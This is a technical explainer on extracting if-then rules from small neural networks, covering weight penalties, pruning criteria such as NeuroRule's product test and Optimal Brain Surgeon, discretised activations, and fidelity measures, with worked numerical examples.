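# Pruning, weight penalties and discretised activations for extracting rules from neural networks

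## Why an ordinary trained network does not read as rules

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network with if-then rules that a person can read and check. It became a research subject at the end of the 1980s, when neural networks often classified cases more accurately than decision trees, which test a case's attributes one after another. People could read a decision tree as a set of rules, but not a table of several hundred weights. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, wrote that people seldom used networks for data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, because the models were incomprehensible and took a long time to train.

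Some researchers dealt with this by simplifying the network before they tried to extract rules from it. They trained it with a penalty that keeps weights small, removed most of its connections and rounded the outputs of the remaining units to a few fixed values. They could then write the rules down almost by hand. The central example is the system in Lu, Setiono and Liu's *NeuroRule* (1995), a paper for database researchers who wanted rules they could verify and turn into queries.

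### A network with one hidden layer

Lu and colleagues tested their system on artificial records of people. Each record has nine attributes, including salary, age and loan size, and the network must classify the person as Group A or Group B. The network takes only binary inputs, so they divided each numeric attribute into intervals and used thermometer coding, which represents a number as a row of bits, each set to 1 when the number reaches that bit's threshold. For example, a salary below 25,000 becomes 000001, and one from 25,000 up to 50,000 becomes 000011. The nine attributes together take up 86 bits.

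Between these inputs and the two outputs (one per group) sits a layer of four hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold τ and passes the result through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

α = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − τ)

The number α is the unit's activation value for that input. Each output unit then forms its own weighted sum of the four activation values, with weights v, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

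S = σ(v₁α₁ + v₂α₂ + v₃α₃ + v₄α₄)

The larger of the two outputs decides the class. An 87th input, fixed at 1, supplies the thresholds, so the network has 87 × 4 weights into the hidden layer and 4 × 2 out of it, or 356 in total. The formula in the paper also gives 356, though the printed total is 386.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error, here the cross-entropy. For each output S, the cross-entropy adds −ln S if the target is 1 and −ln(1 − S) if the target is 0. When the target is 1, an output of 0.9 adds about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.30. The weights start at random values between −1 and 1, and an optimisation routine changes them to lower the total over all training cases until the slope of the error is close to zero. The cross-entropy does not depend on whether a person can follow the resulting weights.

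### What it takes to read a rule off a unit

A classification rule assigns a case to a class if the case meets every condition in the rule, where each condition compares an attribute with a value. One rule in *NeuroRule* puts a person in Group A if their salary is at least 50,000 but below 100,000 and they are under 40. A rule set is a list of such rules plus a default class for cases that no rule covers.

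The obvious way to extract rules from a network is to take it unit by unit. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes these methods, called decompositional, which extract rules from each unit and then combine them. Suppose one rule assigns Group A whenever hidden unit 1 is on and hidden unit 2 is off, and other rules give the inputs that turn those two units on or off. Substituting those rules into the first gives rules that go directly from the inputs to the class.

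Extracting rules from a single unit means finding settings of some inputs that push the weighted sum over the threshold whatever the values of the other inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that most methods assume every unit is either fully on or fully off. Under that assumption, a connection carries either its full weight or nothing, so only the weights need examining.

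Two versions of an invented unit with three binary inputs show how much depends on the assumption. Version A has weights of 8, 8 and −8 and a threshold of 12. Version B has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 and a threshold of 0.6.

| Inputs x₁x₂x₃ | Sum, version A | Activation, version A | Sum, version B | Activation, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | −12 | −1.00 | −0.6 | −0.54 |
| 001 | −20 | −1.00 | −1.0 | −0.76 |
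| 010 | −4 | −1.00 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 011 | −12 | −1.00 | −0.5 | −0.46 |
| 100 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 101 | −12 | −1.00 | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 110 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 111 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.3 | 0.29 |

Version A is already a rule: the unit is on if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and off otherwise. In version B, each of the eight input patterns produces a different activation value, and none of these values is close to either end of the range. If training minimises only the error, there is no reason to expect version A.

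### Two obstacles

A unit with n binary inputs has up to 2ⁿ input patterns. With three inputs, the table of patterns is short enough to print. With seven, there are up to 128 patterns, and Lu and colleagues thought that even seven inputs could make the rules lengthy or complex. Before they removed any connections, each of their hidden units received all 86 coded bits, which allow up to about 8 × 10²⁵ patterns.

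That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because most of those patterns can never occur. For instance, thermometer coding does not allow 000101 as a salary. Multiplying the number of possible values for each attribute gives about 360 million combinations, which is still far too many to list, and the training set contained 1,000 records.

A rule with three conditions covers every pattern that meets them, whatever the remaining bits are, so rules do not have to list patterns one by one. But this only works if the remaining bits hardly matter, and in a fully connected network nearly every input has some weight. Forty inputs with a weight of 0.05 each can together add 2 to a unit's sum, as much as one strong connection, so a rule that leaves them out will sometimes be wrong about the unit's output. Towell and Shavlik traced most of the disagreements between extracted rules and networks to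 this cumulative effect of small weights. They saw no way to limit the kinds of disagreement except by copying the unit and its connections exactly.

The other obstacle is that activation values vary continuously. Over 1,000 records, four hidden units can produce up to 4,000 different numbers, so no finite table maps hidden activations to classes. Calling every positive activation "on" does not solve the problem, because two positive activations can lead to different classes. Suppose version B of the unit above feeds an output with a weight of 5, and the other hidden units together contribute −2. For input 100 the activation is 0.20 and the output is roughly a quarter, while for input 110 the activation is 0.60 and the output is roughly three quarters. The unit is "on" in both cases, but the class differs. The activation needed to change the class depends on the rest of the network, and it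 shifts from one case to the next as the other units' activations change.

### From 1988 to 1997

Zhou dates the field to 1988, when Stephen Gallant published a routine for extracting rules from a simple network that served as the knowledge base of an expert system. Saito and Nakano built a similar system for medical diagnosis the same year. It is debatable whether either system really extracted rules, since Setiono and Liu wrote in *NeuroLinear* that both only explained particular outcomes.

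The main alternatives of the next few years used the weights largely as training had left them. LiMin Fu (1991) searched for subsets of a unit's incoming weights whose sum exceeded its threshold. Towell and Shavlik (1993) averaged similar weights so that a rule could take the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold".

In *GDS*, a paper from the 1993 NIPS conference, Blasig named much the same two obstacles, the spread of information over many weights and the continuous activation. He contrasted his method, which used a penalty during training to push the network towards something that rules could express, with earlier ones that began only after training had finished. On a task of recognising boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of DNA, a network with about 5,000 free parameters ended up with 61 nonzero weights and three working hidden units. This is a large change to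 make to a network for the sake of reading it, and Blasig acknowledged that such restrictions could harm learning on other tasks.

*NeuroRule* and Setiono and Liu's *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* followed in 1995. The latter argued that people regarded networks as black boxes only because they lacked a proper extraction technique. Some researchers doubted that the network had to be simplified first. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun proposed assigning each unit a range of permitted values and deriving rules from the ranges. Duch, in the overview *Understanding the data*, considered the resulting rules numerous and too specific. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from the network's outputs for queried inputs, without examining its internal workings. The same year, Masumi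 Ishikawa combined a penalty on small weights with another that forces hidden outputs to 0 or 1.

Two papers from 1997 extended *NeuroRule*. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) trained another small network for each hidden unit that still had too many inputs after pruning. *NeuroLinear* removed the need for binary inputs, but the conditions in its rules are weighted sums of attributes.

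### Four steps and the networks they leave behind

The procedure penalises weights, prunes connections, discretises activations and then writes the rules, in that order. The first two steps reduce the number of input patterns for each hidden unit. A penalty term, which is a function of the weights added to the training error, makes most weights small. Pruning then removes the connections with small weights and retrains the remaining network. If a hidden unit keeps four binary inputs, it has at most 16 input patterns. Discretising reduces the number of values each hidden unit's activation can take. If three hidden units take three values each, a table of 27 rows covers every combination the hidden layer can pass to the outputs, and one can write rules directly from that table.

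The steps involve four networks, which are easy to confuse, and a rule set. The *unconstrained network* is trained on the task alone, with nothing done to make it readable. The *penalised network* is also fully connected, but its training error included the penalty term. Removing connections from it and retraining the rest gives the *pruned network*. The *discretised network* is the pruned network with each hidden activation replaced by the nearest of a few fixed values, and the *rule set* is extracted from it.

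When people ask what a neural network has learned, most have an unconstrained network in mind. The *NeuroRule* procedure never trains one, because Lu and colleagues include the penalty in the function they minimise from the start. It is therefore unclear whether the rules show what an ordinary network would have learned from the data or what a simpler network learned instead, and the answer may differ from task to task.

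### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

The usual measures go back to the survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Zhou gives working definitions of its criteria. Accuracy is the share of cases to which the rules assign the correct class. Fidelity is the share of cases to which the rules assign the same class as the network, right or wrong. (There is a further criterion, consistency, which a method meets if the rules from different training sessions classify test cases alike.)

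Rules can match a network's accuracy without matching all its predictions. Suppose that there are 100 test cases and two classes, and that the network and the rules each get 90 cases right. If they fail on the same ten cases, they always agree and fidelity is 100%, but if they fail on entirely different cases, they disagree on 20 and fidelity is 80%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rule set describes a network. Fidelity also depends on which network the rules are compared with. Rules that match the discretised network on every case may still disagree with the penalised network, and may disagree more with an unconstrained one trained on the same data.

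The survey's framework measures comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. These counts make methods easy to compare, but they are a crude measure of whether anyone understands the result. Setiono and Liu extracted two rules and a default from a network that diagnoses heart disease, which is very short by this measure. But the first rule's single condition is an inequality over a weighted sum of seven inputs.

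## Training with penalties on the weights

Training with a penalty lowers the sum E + λP instead of the error E alone. P adds up one term for each weight, and λ is the penalty's strength, which sets how much P counts against the error. The simplest training routine, gradient descent, moves every weight a little at a time against the slope of this sum:

change in w = −η(∂E/∂w + λP′(w))

Here η is the step size, ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error, and P′(w) is the slope of the weight's penalty term. The weight stops moving when the two slopes cancel. If the error barely depends on a weight, ∂E/∂w is close to zero and the penalty shrinks the weight. If many classifications depend on it, the weight shrinks only until the error rises as fast as the penalty falls.

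The penalties tried for rule extraction differ mainly in how P′ changes with the size of the weight. This affects which weights become small enough to remove, and sometimes which inputs appear in the rules.

### Squares and absolute values

The best-known penalty is weight decay, P = w². Its slope is 2w, so each step removes a fixed fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1%, a useless weight of 0.1 falls to 0.037 after 100 steps and to 0.013 after 200, but it never reaches zero. The penalty also pushes a weight of 3 toward zero thirty times as hard as a weight of 0.1. This is the opposite of what rule extraction needs, because the rules have to express the large weights.

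Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting penalises the absolute value of each weight instead, P = |w|. The slope is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, so the penalty shrinks each weight by a fixed amount per step. At 0.001 per step, a useless weight of 0.1 reaches zero after 100 steps, while a weight of 3 loses only a thirtieth of its size. Ishikawa (1992) wrote in *モジュール構造ニューラルネットワークの学習*, a Japanese paper on modular networks, that this forgetting makes unnecessary links fade out and leaves a skeletal network. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994) used the method to find Boolean functions that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous.

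The penalty also makes necessary weights smaller than they would be if the network were trained on the error alone. In a late stage of training, Ishikawa's 1996 version therefore penalises only weights below a threshold.

### A cost that levels off

A penalty can also spare large weights by its shape. In 1991 Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, described a term that Rumelhart had proposed four years earlier:

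P = (w/w₀)² / (1 + (w/w₀)²)

The penalty is close to zero for weights much smaller than the scale w₀ and approaches 1 for weights much larger than w₀, so the sum over all weights roughly counts the large ones. When w₀ is very large, the penalty reduces to weight decay, which Hinton and Le Cun had each proposed in 1987.

Weigend and colleagues wanted to improve forecasts, not extract rules. They interpreted the penalty as an assumption, made before the network sees any data, that relevant weights can have any size up to some maximum, while weights that merely reflect noise cluster around zero. A penalised network therefore depends on both the data and a prior belief that few connections matter, whether or not this is true of the task.

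The penalty in *NeuroRule* adds a squared term to this one. In Setiono (1997), in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, the first part discourages unnecessary connections and the second keeps weights from becoming excessively large. For a single weight it is:

P = ε₁ · βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ · w²

The constant β does the work of 1/w₀², and ε₁ and ε₂ are the strengths of the two parts, so there is no separate λ. The slope of the saturating term, leaving out ε₁, follows from the quotient rule:

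(2βw(1 + βw²) − βw² · 2βw) / (1 + βw²)² = 2βw / (1 + βw²)²

Lu and colleagues do not report the values they used for the three constants. In *Re-visiting Backpropagation Network Optimization*, Goh and Abidi (1999) later tested the same penalty with β set to 10. With β at 10 and each penalty at a strength of 1, the slopes of the three penalties compare as follows.

| Weight | Squares, 2w | Absolute values | Saturating term, β = 10 |
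|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.007 |

The saturating term pushes a weight of 0.1 about ten times as hard as a weight of 1, and more than 200 times as hard as a weight of 3. Its slope peaks at w = 1/√(3β), here about 0.18, and falls towards zero for larger weights. Near w = 0 the term is approximately βw², which is weight decay with a coefficient of 10. Small weights therefore shrink quickly, but by a fraction of their size at each step, as under ordinary decay.

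Few weights trained with Setiono's penalty reach exactly zero. Both parts of the penalty have a slope of zero at w = 0, so a weight can rest there only if the slope of the error is also zero. The absolute value of a weight has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, so a penalty on the absolute value holds a weight at zero as long as the error's slope is smaller in magnitude than the strength of the penalty.

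An invented case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the error is ½(w − a)², so that a is the best weight for the error alone, and give each penalty a strength of 0.1. The weight then settles at these values:

| Best weight for the error alone | With squares | With absolute values | With the saturating term, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.998 |

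The squared penalty shrinks both weights by a sixth. The absolute-value penalty reduces the small weight to zero and takes 0.1 off the large one. The saturating term barely changes the large weight and cuts the small one to a third of its size, but the small weight must still be deleted afterwards. Setiono's penalty, however, is smooth everywhere, which suits the BFGS routine that Lu and colleagues used for training. BFGS chooses its steps by estimating how the slope changes between points, and a corner in the penalty would disrupt that estimate.

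The squared term matters because the cross-entropy error keeps falling as weights grow, even after the network classifies every training case correctly. If an output unit with a target of 1 receives a sum of 3, its output is 0.953 and the error is 0.049. Doubling the weights into that unit doubles the sum to 6 and reduces the error to 0.0025. The saturating term does little to limit this growth, since it rises only from 0.989 to 0.997 when a weight goes from 3 to 6, while the squared term rises from 9 to 36. Large weights would also make pruning harder, because the test for deleting a connection into a hidden unit multiplies its weight by the weights that lead out of the unit.

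A small ε₂ is enough. Goh and Abidi set it to a ten-thousandth of ε₁. With β = 10, the squared part of the penalty then pulls weights toward zero more strongly than the other part only when their magnitude exceeds about 5.6.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose two binary inputs have the same value in every training case, and a hidden unit needs a total weight of 2 from them. The error depends only on the total, so it cannot distinguish weights of 1 and 1 from weights of 2 and 0. The penalties can:

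| Weights | Squares | Absolute values | Saturating term, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.98 |

With squares the cheapest choice is to share the weight equally. With absolute values every split between two positive weights costs the same. With the saturating term it is cheapest to load nearly everything on one input. (The exact minimum is at about 1.999 and 0.001, another weight that stops just short of zero.)

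Weigend and colleagues worked out that two equal weights give the smallest penalty when their total is below about 1.1 times w₀. Above that, the penalty is smallest when one weight carries most of the total. With β = 10, w₀ is about 0.32, so the change comes at a total of roughly 0.35.

In an unconstrained network, the error would change both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them would stay as it was at the random start. Weights that started at 0.7 and −0.3 would end at 1.5 and 0.5. The saturating term pushes the weight of 0.5 toward zero about fifteen times as hard as the weight of 1.5. Whenever their sum drops below 2, the error raises both weights equally, so the smaller one regains less than it lost and shrinks until it is almost zero.

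The penalised network thus relies on one input where the unconstrained network relied on both, and the random starting weights determine which one. A second training run could produce a rule about the other input that fits the training cases equally well. The two rules would give different answers on new cases where the inputs differ, and there would be no way to tell from the training data which was right. Real inputs seldom match in every case, but they often overlap partly, as salary and commission do in the *NeuroRule* data.

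### Pulling weights to chosen values

Removing weights shortens the list of inputs to a hidden unit, but it does not make the unit switch cleanly between on and off. Weigend and colleagues trained a network with 61 inputs and five hidden units to predict the exchange rate between the German mark and the US dollar. Only one or two of the hidden units survived. The remaining weights into them were small, and their activation values stayed between −0.4 and 0.4, where the S-shaped curve is nearly a straight line. A linear network did about as well. It would be hard to write a rule containing "if hidden unit 1 is on" for such a network.

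*NeuroRule* leaves this problem until after pruning. Blasig dealt with it during training, by choosing weights that force every unit to its extremes. His method, GDS, pulls each weight w towards −6, 0 or 6 and each bias b towards −3 or 3. (A bias is a constant added to the weighted sum, the negative of a threshold.) The penalties are distances from those values:

penalty on a bias = |3 − |b||

penalty on a weight = |w| if |w| < Θ, and |6 − |w|| otherwise

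The penalty pulls a weight towards zero if its magnitude is below the cutoff Θ, and towards 6 or −6 if it is above. Θ starts at 1.5 and the initial weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so at first the penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and only the error can push one past the cutoff. After every 100 training patterns Blasig lowered Θ by half a percent, reasoning that superfluous weights would already have decayed. He observed that weights that passed the cutoff soon reached ±6 and rarely came back. A weight that gets ahead early therefore tends to stay ahead, just as one of two identical inputs keeps its early lead under the saturating term.

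A unit acts as a logical gate if its weights are multiples of 6 and its bias is an odd multiple of 3. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the weighted inputs add up to a multiple of 6. Adding the bias gives an odd multiple of 3, which cannot lie between −3 and 3. Since the hyperbolic tangent of 3 is 0.995, the unit is always almost fully on or fully off.

For example, a unit with three weights of 6 and a bias of −9 computes "at least two of these three inputs are 1":

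| Inputs equal to 1 | Sum | Activation value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −1.000 |
| 1 | −3 | −0.995 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.000 |

In general, a bias of 3 − 6m turns the unit on when at least m of its inputs are 1, and a weight of −6 negates an input. Blasig's penalty keeps the bias at ±3, and extra inputs that always equal 1 make up the rest. For example, a total bias of −9 consists of a bias of −3 and one constant input with a weight of −6. In his DNA network, one hidden unit turns on if at least four of five neighbouring nucleotides match a pattern.

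MLP2LN, a method by Duch and colleagues, uses weights of −1, 0 and 1. Its penalty on each weight is:

P = (λ₁/2) · w² + (λ₂/2) · w²(w − 1)²(w + 1)²

The first part of the penalty is weight decay. The second is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and positive everywhere else. Its slope, λ₂w(w² − 1)(3w² − 1), changes sign at about ±0.58, so weights between those points move towards 0 and weights outside them move towards 1 or −1.

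A unit with weights this small acts as a gate only if its sigmoid is steep. With binary inputs the weighted sum is a whole number, so a threshold halfway between two whole numbers is always at least 0.5 away from it. An ordinary sigmoid gives only 0.62 when the sum is 0.5 above the threshold. Duch and colleagues therefore made the sigmoid steeper as training went on. A sigmoid ten times as steep gives 0.993 at the same point and 0.007 at 0.5 below the threshold. Steepening the sigmoid has the same effect as multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same factor, so the two methods produce much the same kind of unit.

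Soft weight-sharing learns which values to pull the weights towards. *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1992) models the distribution of weights as a mixture of bell curves and adjusts the curves along with the weights, so the weights gather into groups with similar values. Equal weights suit the "at least M of N" rules that Towell and Shavlik used, but the groups can form at any value, including values too small to push a unit's output to its extremes.

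Fixed values had little effect on accuracy in one of Blasig's two experiments. On the DNA task, GDS misclassified 6.75% of the test cases and an ordinary network 6.77%. GDS did worse at predicting whether German interest rates would rise or fall, with an error rate of 25% against about 20% for an ordinary network. The test set was a fifth of the 226 cases, so the gap amounts to two or three cases. The ordinary network also received the raw numbers, while GDS first turned them into thermometer codes, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

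Units that are only on or off can compute fewer functions than the same number of graded units. Blasig suggested that if training cannot lower the error and the penalty together, another type of rule may fit the task better.

### Choosing the strength

None of these papers derives the right penalty strength, λ, from theory. Weigend and colleagues found that the penalty had no effect if λ was too small and drove all the weights to zero if λ was too large. A value that worked on an easy problem could be too large for a hard one, and the best value could change during a single training run.

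They therefore started with λ = 0 and adjusted it after each pass through the training data. As long as the error was below a target or still falling, they raised λ by a few millionths. If the error was above the target and had just risen, they lowered λ by the same amount, or cut it by a tenth if the error was also above its long-term average. In the exchange-rate network, the error reached its target after about 230 passes. From then on, λ grew and weights disappeared, while the training error stayed roughly constant. They set the target just below the error of random guessing because they expected a lower one to make the network fit noise.

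Blasig's schedule is simpler. He also began with λ = 0, and after every 100 patterns he raised λ by 0.001 if the error was below a tolerance level and lowered it by 0.001 if the error was above. He recommended a tolerance slightly higher than the error that a network without a penalty can reach, so the network is already close to a trained unconstrained one when λ first rises. The *NeuroRule* procedure has no equivalent point. Saving a copy of Blasig's network then would allow a direct comparison with the final rules, though he reports no such comparison.

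The first sign that a penalty is too strong is lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues describe choosing ε₁ and ε₂ as a trade-off in which larger values allow more connections to be removed but make the network less accurate. In the extreme case, every weight is close to zero and both outputs are close to 0.5 whatever the input.

Dead hidden units are another symptom. The error gradient for a weight into a hidden unit scales with the unit's outgoing weights. Once the outgoing weights are near zero, the error no longer opposes the penalty on the incoming weights, so they decay too. Weigend and colleagues saw this in the exchange-rate network, where the dead units' incoming weights had also decayed.

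A dead unit is hard to revive. When all its incoming weights are zero, its hyperbolic tangent activation is zero, so the gradient of the error with respect to its outgoing weights is zero too, and lowering λ does not bring the unit back. Losing the unit shortens the rules, which is useful if the network did not need it, but a problem if accuracy fell when the unit died.

A penalty that is too weak is easy to miss because the network classifies well, but many weights have middling sizes and few are small enough to delete. Goh and Abidi tested how the number of deletable weights depends on ε₁ by raising it from zero in steps of 0.005 on two small data sets of 24 and 625 cases. Stronger penalties allowed them to delete more connections, in some cases half of them, but only up to a point. When ε₁ was above 0.02, training failed to converge within about a million cycles.

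Goh and Abidi also trained networks with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but none of those for the larger data set could learn the task under any penalty they tried. They suspected that the penalty adds local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change raises the sum of error and penalty, and that cross-entropy, being steeper, helps training get past them.

The limit of 0.02 does not suit training sets of every size, because the cross-entropy in *NeuroRule* is a sum over all training cases, whereas the penalty depends only on the weights. With ten times as many similar records, the error term is about ten times as large, so ε₁ and ε₂ would have to grow by the same factor to keep the balance between error and penalty.

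## Removing connections and retraining

Training with Setiono's penalty leaves a fully connected network in which many weights are small and almost none are zero. Pruning deletes some of these connections for good and retrains the others. Lu and colleagues do this in a loop. They choose two tolerances, η₁ and η₂, that add up to less than 0.5, and proceed as follows:

1. Train the fully connected network to a chosen accuracy, and until every output is within η₁ of its target on each correctly classified case.
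2. Delete a weight w from an input to a hidden unit if |v·w| ≤ 4η₂ for every weight v that leads from that unit to an output.
3. Delete a weight v from a hidden unit to an output if |v| ≤ 4η₂.
4. If no weight meets either condition, delete the input weight whose largest product |v·w| is the smallest.
5. Retrain. Stop if the accuracy has fallen below an acceptable level, and otherwise go back to step 2.

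The loop ends when a network fails the accuracy test, so the user needs a saved copy of the previous network.

A hidden unit is removed once it has lost all its connections to the outputs. The product |v·w| is then zero for each of its incoming weights, so the next pass deletes those weights. An input is removed when it loses its last connection, so it cannot appear in any rule.

### Where the factor of 4 comes from

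Inputs lie between 0 and 1, so deleting a weight w changes the hidden unit's sum by at most |w|. The hyperbolic tangent's slope is at most 1, so the activation value also changes by at most |w|, and the sum entering an output changes by at most |v·w|. The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 1/4 where σ(z) = 1/2. The output therefore changes by at most |v·w|/4, which is no more than η₂ if |v·w| ≤ 4η₂.

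The condition on output weights follows in the same way. Activation values lie between −1 and 1, so deleting an output weight v changes the output unit's weighted sum by at most |v| and its output by at most |v|/4.

With η₁ = 0.35 and η₂ = 0.1, the limit on the product is 0.4. A connection with w = 0.5 into a hidden unit with v = 0.8 just qualifies for removal. Before the deletion, a correctly classified case has an output of at least 0.65 for its own class and at most 0.35 for the other. Afterwards, the output is at least 0.55 for its own class and at most 0.45 for the other, so the classification is the same.

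The actual change is often much smaller. If the deletion lowers the hidden unit's sum from 2.5 to 2.0, where the hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat, the activation falls from 0.987 to 0.964 and the output changes by less than 0.005.

Goh and Abidi derived the condition for sigmoid hidden units. Two slopes of at most 1/4 give |v·w| ≤ 16η₂, which looks four times as lenient as the condition for tanh units. Their sigmoid networks lost more connections, but not four times as many, and they attributed the shortfall to the randomness of training. The identity tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1 suggests a simpler reason. A sigmoid unit needs incoming and outgoing weights twice as large to match a tanh unit (and a shift in the output's threshold). The products are then four times as large, which cancels the advantage.

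Goh and Abidi also found that setting η₁ and η₂ about equal worked best. A larger η₂ allows more deletions but requires a smaller η₁, and the network then takes longer to train or never reaches the required margin.

### Several deletions in one pass

The guarantee covers only one deletion, but steps 2 and 3 delete every weight that qualifies. Two deletions at the limit can move an output by up to 0.2, for example from 0.65 to 0.45. The bounds for ten deletions add up to 1.0, the sigmoid's whole range.

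Because both curves flatten out, the actual shift is smaller, but it can still change the class. For example, ten weights of 0.5 might feed the same hidden unit, whose v is 0.8, with all ten inputs equal to 1. Deleting the weights, each of which meets the condition, lowers the unit's sum by 5. If the sum goes from 2.5 to −2.5, the activation value goes from 0.987 to −0.987, and an output of 0.65 falls to 0.28, which puts the case in the wrong class.

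A stricter test would require the products of all the weights deleted in one pass to total at most 4η₂. Ten equal products would then have to be 0.04 or less each. Deleting one weight at a time would also work, provided that each retraining brought the outputs back within η₁ of their targets. But Lu and colleagues cut their example network from 356 connections to 17, and doing that one weight at a time would have taken more than 300 rounds of retraining.

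Step 4 has no guarantee. If the smallest remaining product is 2.4, the deletion could move an output by up to 0.6, and only retraining shows whether the network can do without the connection. Forced deletions probably become common late in pruning, when mostly large weights remain. The bound is therefore a quick way to pick candidates, while the accuracy check in step 5 guards against harmful deletions. That check measures only the share of correct cases, so the outputs may no longer be within η₁ of their targets when the next pass begins.

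### Other ways to choose a connection

The simplest alternative is to delete the smallest weights. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, instead estimated how much the training error would rise after each deletion, which they called the weight's saliency. When training has reached a minimum, the slope of the error is zero, so the rise depends on how sharply the error curves:

saliency = ½hw²

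Here h is the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight. A small weight can have a high saliency if the error curves steeply around it.

This estimate assumes that the other weights stay where they are. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights. It also calculates how the remaining weights should change to make up for the deleted one. If [H⁻¹] stands for the weight's own entry on the diagonal of the inverse matrix, the saliency becomes:

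saliency = w² / (2[H⁻¹])

An invented example with three connections, A, B and C, shows how much the choices can differ. The inputs to A and C overlap, and the second derivative for that pair of weights is 4. B is independent of both.

| Connection | Weight | h | Rise in error if the others stay fixed | Rise in error if the others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
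| C | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Deleting the smallest weight removes A, and Optimal Brain Damage removes B. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes C and raises A's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 to compensate. All three methods start from the same trained weights, but the resulting rules would contain different inputs.

Hassibi and Stork compared three methods of choosing which weight to delete from a nine-weight network trained on exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each method selected a different weight. After deletion by size or by Optimal Brain Damage, no amount of retraining enabled the network to solve the problem again. After deletion by Optimal Brain Surgeon, it solved the problem without retraining. From other starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes selected a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

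The product test in *NeuroRule* uses v as well as w, so a small weight into an influential hidden unit can stay. But the test does not use the data. If an input bit is 1 in only ten of 1,000 records, its weight has little effect on the total error and a small second derivative, but the test treats it like any other weight. The test also does not account for overlap between inputs.

The methods differ greatly in cost. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe a brute-force method that sets each weight to zero in turn, measures the change in error and restores the weight if the error rises too much. For n weights and P training cases, the work grows roughly as follows:

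| Method | What it computes for each weight | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | The weight's magnitude | A look at the weights |
| Product test | The largest possible change in an output | A look at the weights |
| Optimal Brain Damage | The estimated rise in error, other weights fixed | About one gradient calculation, P·n |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | The estimated rise in error, other weights adjusted | P·n² per deletion |
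| Trying each deletion | The actual rise in error, other weights fixed | P·n² per pass |

Trying every deletion once takes about P·n² operations for P records and n weights, or about 127 million for a network of 356 weights and 1,000 records. A more cautious brute-force version deletes only the least damaging weight in each pass, and Reed and Marks estimate that it takes up to P·n³ operations in total, here about 45 billion. Optimal Brain Surgeon saves little computation over trying every deletion once, but it has the advantage of adjusting the other weights.

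### Pruning on problems with known rules

Hassibi and Stork named rule extraction as one of the aims of pruning and tested their method on the MONK's problems, three artificial tasks from a 1991 competition between learning methods. Each case is a robot with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour, and a logical rule determines its class. The starting networks came from the competition and had already been trained with weight decay.

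| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

Pruning removed 76%, 62% and 90% of the weights, without retraining. Hassibi and Stork thought the pruned networks were simple enough that the original rules could be recovered, for instance with Towell and Shavlik's method, but they did not report any extracted rules.

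The third network probably would not have yielded the whole rule. In MONK 3, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. (Some of the training labels are deliberately wrong.) The second half of the rule alone correctly classifies 420 of the 432 possible robots, or 97.2%, which matches the network's test accuracy. Four weights can also express that half: one from each of the two inputs, one to the output and one threshold. The network most likely lacked the part about the sword before pruning too, because the 39-weight version had the same test accuracy.

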